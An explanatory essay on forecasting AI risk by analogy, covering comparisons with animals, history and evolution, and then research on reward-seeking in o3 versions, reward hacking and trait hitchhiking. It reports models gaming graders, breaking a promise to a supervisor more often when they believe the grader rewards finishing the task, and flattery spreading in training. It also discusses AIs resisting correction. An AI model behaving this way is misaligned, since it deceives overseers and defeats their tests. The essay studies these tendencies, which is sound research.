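Chimpanzees are dangerous pets partly because nobody has bred them to live with people, whereas people have bred dogs for friendliness for thousands of years. Developers also select AI models for good behaviour, which supports the comparison with golden retrievers. However, breeders can watch how an adult dog behaves before breeding from it, and no dog behaves well because it has worked out what the breeder wants, as an AI model might. Which analogy fits better therefore depends on how well developers can observe the traits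 they are selecting for, and researchers can study that without mentioning animals.

### Can a forecast avoid comparisons?

Barnett described his own picture of the future as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. He expected AI systems to learn from human data, fill human-shaped roles and provide friendship to hundreds of millions of people. Engineers would inspect and select these systems, progress would probably be gradual, and regulation would increase dramatically.

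One reader replied that Barnett couldn't appeal to facts about "real AIs", because those systems don't exist yet. An extrapolation also assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respect, and calling it "straightforward" doesn't explain which respect or why. The reader thought this was worse than an explicit analogy, which at least lets other people see the argument.

Nobody can forecast AI without comparing it to something, but some comparisons have much more in common with their target than others. This year's models are a closer comparison for next year's than chimpanzees are, because next year's models will probably come from the same companies and be built with similar methods and data. That advantage shrinks for forecasts about systems far more capable than people, which are the subject of most of the disagreement.

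We can also check Barnett's forecast. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, as he expected, but the American president was still telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. We can't check the chimpanzee analogy in this way because it included no date or measurable prediction.

Another reader argued that most people need something concrete to be persuaded, so campaigners who gave up analogies would lose to those who kept them. That may be true, but it applies equally to misleading analogies. His better suggestion was that a writer who uses a comparison in a longer text should add a plausible rival and explain which one fits better. Under that rule, Cotra would have had to discuss the golden retriever herself.

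Barnett makes a strong case against using analogies as evidence of how likely a disaster is, but a weaker one against using them to find questions. He also said he wasn't against analogies in every case.

### Neustadt and May's lists

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials at Harvard, set out a procedure for using history in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before considering any precedent, officials should sort their beliefs about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. Then they should list the similarities and differences between the present and each past case that comes to mind.

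One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, which many officials compared to the pandemic of 1918. The lists might have looked like this:

- **Known.** A new flu virus had infected perhaps 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them.
- **Unclear.** Nobody could tell whether it would spread beyond the base, or how severe it would be.
- **Presumed.** It could kill on the scale of 1918.

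President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The epidemic never came, and in December officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare form of paralysis. By then, about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

At a meeting early in the scare, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would persuade officials to store the vaccine instead of giving it to people straight away. His colleagues did not pursue the question. Neustadt and May recommended that officials always ask it: which new facts, if they arrived by a certain date, would change what we presume? The question is useful because it makes people decide what would count against a comparison before they become attached to it.

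The lists work only if officials sort items honestly, since an official can always write a presumption under "known". They also don't show which differences are critical. We need the prior association to identify those, so Bartha's conditions are a natural next step once the lists are complete.

### Kohler's seven comparisons

Kevin Kohler applied a similar method to AI itself. He chose seven well-known comparisons, recorded who uses each one, and listed likenesses and differences for all of them. He thought no precedent could match AI on the fifty or more features that matter for governing it, so people who rely on a single comparison are likely to miss something. Besides nuclear fission, the brain and the neocortex (the brain's outer layer), he covered four others:

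| Comparison | A likeness | A difference |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Most industries can use it | Electrification never caused widespread fear of mass unemployment |
| Industrial Revolution | Owners may gain long before workers do | It mainly changed industry, while AI also affects services |
| Climate change | Each country would like others to bear the cost of restraint | Climate scientists agree much more about the cause and the danger |
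| Aliens | Their minds could be very different from ours | AI learns from human writing and depends on human infrastructure |

Putting the comparisons side by side makes it harder to pick one just because it supports the conclusion you want. Someone who is optimistic about jobs because AI is "the new electricity" has to explain why the Industrial Revolution, in which many workers lost their livelihoods, is not the better guide. Kohler thinks the Industrial Revolution is the better guide on jobs.

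He also found a mistake in a popular lesson from nuclear history. Leó Szilárd persuaded physicists to keep some of their results secret, and people often claim that this stopped Germany from learning that pure enough graphite would work in a reactor. Kohler cites the historian Mark Walker, who found in German records that a physicist had worked this out and told the army how to make pure graphite. Germany chose heavy water mainly because of cost. Even a careful comparison between AI and nuclear physics can mislead if it starts from a false account of the history.

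Kohler did not rank the comparisons or say which of his similarities matter for which conclusion. His lists are therefore a good place to start checking an argument, but they aren't enough on their own.

### When several comparisons count as one

Several comparisons that point the same way strengthen an argument more when they are independent than when they rest on the same assumption. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI will escape human control, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that each of three comparisons is good enough to double the odds. If the comparisons are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 4, a chance of 67 per cent, but if all three rest on the same assumption, they should double the odds only once, to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent.

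We can test whether comparisons are independent by asking what discovery would defeat each one. The comparisons with a chimpanzee, an alien and a disloyal adviser to a child monarch all depend on AI having goals that conflict with ours. If researchers found that training reliably gives AI the goals its developers intend, all three would fail. The comparison with oil would survive, because it depends on AI being obedient and the danger coming from its owners. So citing all three of the first group adds little to citing one, but the oil comparison adds a separate reason to worry. The two kinds of comparison can't both describe the same AI, though, so together they support the claim that something will go wrong, but not any particular account of how.

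### The comparison with human evolution

The best-known explanation of why AI would have goals that conflict with ours is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more surviving descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls this the central analogy for his view that an AI could become very capable without keeping the goals its developers tried to give it.

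The prior association has three parts:

1. Selection depends on results. A gene spreads if its carriers leave more descendants, whatever those carriers want.
2. For most of human history, people who wanted sex had children, whether or not they wanted children. Selection therefore had little reason to produce a desire for descendants as such.
3. Contraception separated sex from reproduction, and people went on wanting sex.

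AI training may work similarly. It strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Several goals could earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour in a new situation. We know of nothing that rules this out, so the idea deserves investigation.

The researcher Quintin Pope objected that contraception is not an example of training followed by use, because people never stop learning. Someone born in 1990 learned what to want during a modern childhood, and someone born 50,000 years ago learned it during a very different one. In Pope's terms, they are two separate training runs, so we should expect them to behave differently. The worry about AI, by contrast, concerns a single model that learns in one setting and then misbehaves in another.

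Defenders can reply that selection acts on genes and not directly on brains. Human genes have changed little in 50,000 years, yet people with those genes now have fewer children than they could. This is a fair description of evolution, but it changes the conclusion about AI. Genes set up a brain that then learns for itself, so their closest counterpart is the method a company uses to train its models, not a finished model. The lesson would be that a method that produced good models in the past may produce bad ones from new data, which is useful to know but isn't what Soares was warning about.

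Pope prefers to compare AI training to what a person learns in a lifetime, but that comparison doesn't clearly favour optimism either. A child whose parents reward good marks may come to care more about marks than learning, but many children grow up with roughly the values their parents taught them.

Another objection is that evolution did rather well at getting humans to reproduce. The writer Jacob Cannell pointed out in 2023 that there are 8 billion people, which makes us extremely successful by that standard. Contraception is recent, and if a desire for large families is partly inherited, selection may still make it more common. AI developers can likewise correct a wrong goal in the next round of training, if they notice it and the AI doesn't prevent them.

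Another difference may be critical. Our early ancestors could not have wanted to spread their genes, because nobody knew that genes existed. A language model has read a great deal about what people want before developers begin to train it with rewards, so developers may be able to strengthen a goal it already understands. But it has also read about how developers grade AI models, and it could learn to aim for a good grade instead.

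None of this yields a probability. Suppose two goals earn the same reward in every training task. Training then strengthens them equally, so if the intended goal was four times as likely as the other at the start, it is still four times as likely at the end, and the chance of the wrong goal is 20 per cent. If the wrong goal was 99 times as likely at the start, the chance is 99 per cent. The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another, but not how often that will happen. Evolution is a single case, nobody knows its starting odds, and knowing them wouldn't help us estimate the odds for AI.

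Neustadt and May's procedure exposes the weak points. We know that training rewards results. It is unclear what goals, if any, the largest models have. People who rely on the evolution analogy presume that wrong goals are common, survive later training and would lead a capable AI to resist correction. Alexander's question is what evidence would change their minds, and some of that evidence now exists.

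### Wrong goals without evolution

The simplest evidence comes from a video game. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player often ran past it to the end. It had learned to run right, which during training had earned the same reward as looking for the coin.

The coin example answers Pope's objection because a single model learned in one setting and failed in another, with no further training in between. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions it alongside a medical system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital took them. Neither example relies on an analogy with apes, but a player running past a coin is very different from an AI resisting its developers.

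Højmark and colleagues studied a more worrying possibility, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader will reward. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a program that checks its answers or another AI model. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

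Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by doing something the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that sees how to cheat on a programming test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves exactly as the developers wanted, so they can't detect the reward-seeking from its answers.

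To get around this, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = how often the first copy used that style − how often the second copy did.

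The gap should be about zero if the models ignore the grader and negative if they follow the users. Setting the grader against the users matters because a model that had read only about the grader's taste might have assumed that users liked the style too, and adopted it for that reason.

The researchers tested several versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, stayed fairly close to zero.

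They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
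|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The last two columns show why ordinary tests can mislead. If developers had tested both versions only when the models believed that honesty was advantageous, they would have seen broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent and concluded that training had made the model more honest.

Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a real model, so Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

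The results may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That could be because Olmo's training was different, or because the effect is less general than it looked. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that OpenAI's customers used.

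Even with these gaps, the experiments, unlike the evolution analogy, measure how strong a tendency is in a particular model and whether training increased it, and a failed replication can count against them.

### How traits spread in training

Researchers have also begun to replace the loose likeness between training and evolution with equations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how common a trait becomes during training and found that it was the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970:

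change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

In this equation, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The last term is the average change in the trait within each answer. It is zero for any trait we can judge from the answer alone, such as flattery, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

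Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. Flattery rises to 24 per cent, and the covariance equals that increase, 0.04. Even if the developers rewarded only correct answers, flattery spreads if the flattering answers happened to be correct more often. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker.

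In a small simulation with 8,192 possible question-answer pairs, they kept the reward the same and varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers. The trait became more common when it correlated with good answers and less common when it correlated with bad ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong, and rewarded only correctness. The equation closely matched the measured change in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model.

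Biologists and AI researchers can use the same equation, but this supports the evolution analogy less than it seems to, because the Price equation follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance. It holds for any population whose members become more or less common, including brands of soap. Researchers still have to measure which traits go along with reward in each model, because the equation doesn't specify them.

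Soubki and colleagues also illustrate hitchhiking with an awkward example, the long-tailed widowbird, though the derivation doesn't depend on it. In the 1982 experiment they cite, males with extra feathers glued to their tails did better at attracting mates. This suggests that long tails contribute to reproductive success, but Soubki and colleagues say that a male's very long tail only correlates with it.

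Researchers also want to predict which traits training will favour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for separating the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

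Suppose a company runs 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practiced in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, that falls to 10. A habit that helps with every task, such as working out what the grader wants, can be practiced in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion. The conclusion holds only if reward-seeking helps on average and a model that learns it on one task carries it over to others at least as well as it carries over ordinary skills. *Physics of RL* also treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, a simplification it calls unrealistic. It recommends building small models in which researchers can set how much reward-seeking helps and how well it carries over, then test whether the prediction holds.

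Varied training could also favour good habits, because doing what the user asked works on many kinds of task too. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, and the improvement carried over to most of more than 50 other tests. That result would be hard to explain with a theory that predicted only the spread of bad traits. It should also be read with caution, because a reward-seeking model would do well on honesty tests too if it could tell what they were for.

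Direct evidence about today's models is a limited guide to future ones, as Barnett's critics would recognise. Apollo Research writes in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and it now gives priority to studying how training shapes behaviour. Anyone who uses o3 to predict what a model trained in 2027 will do is still reasoning from one case to another. But both models, unlike apes, will have learned from graded tasks, and researchers can repeat the measurement on the new model before its developer releases it.
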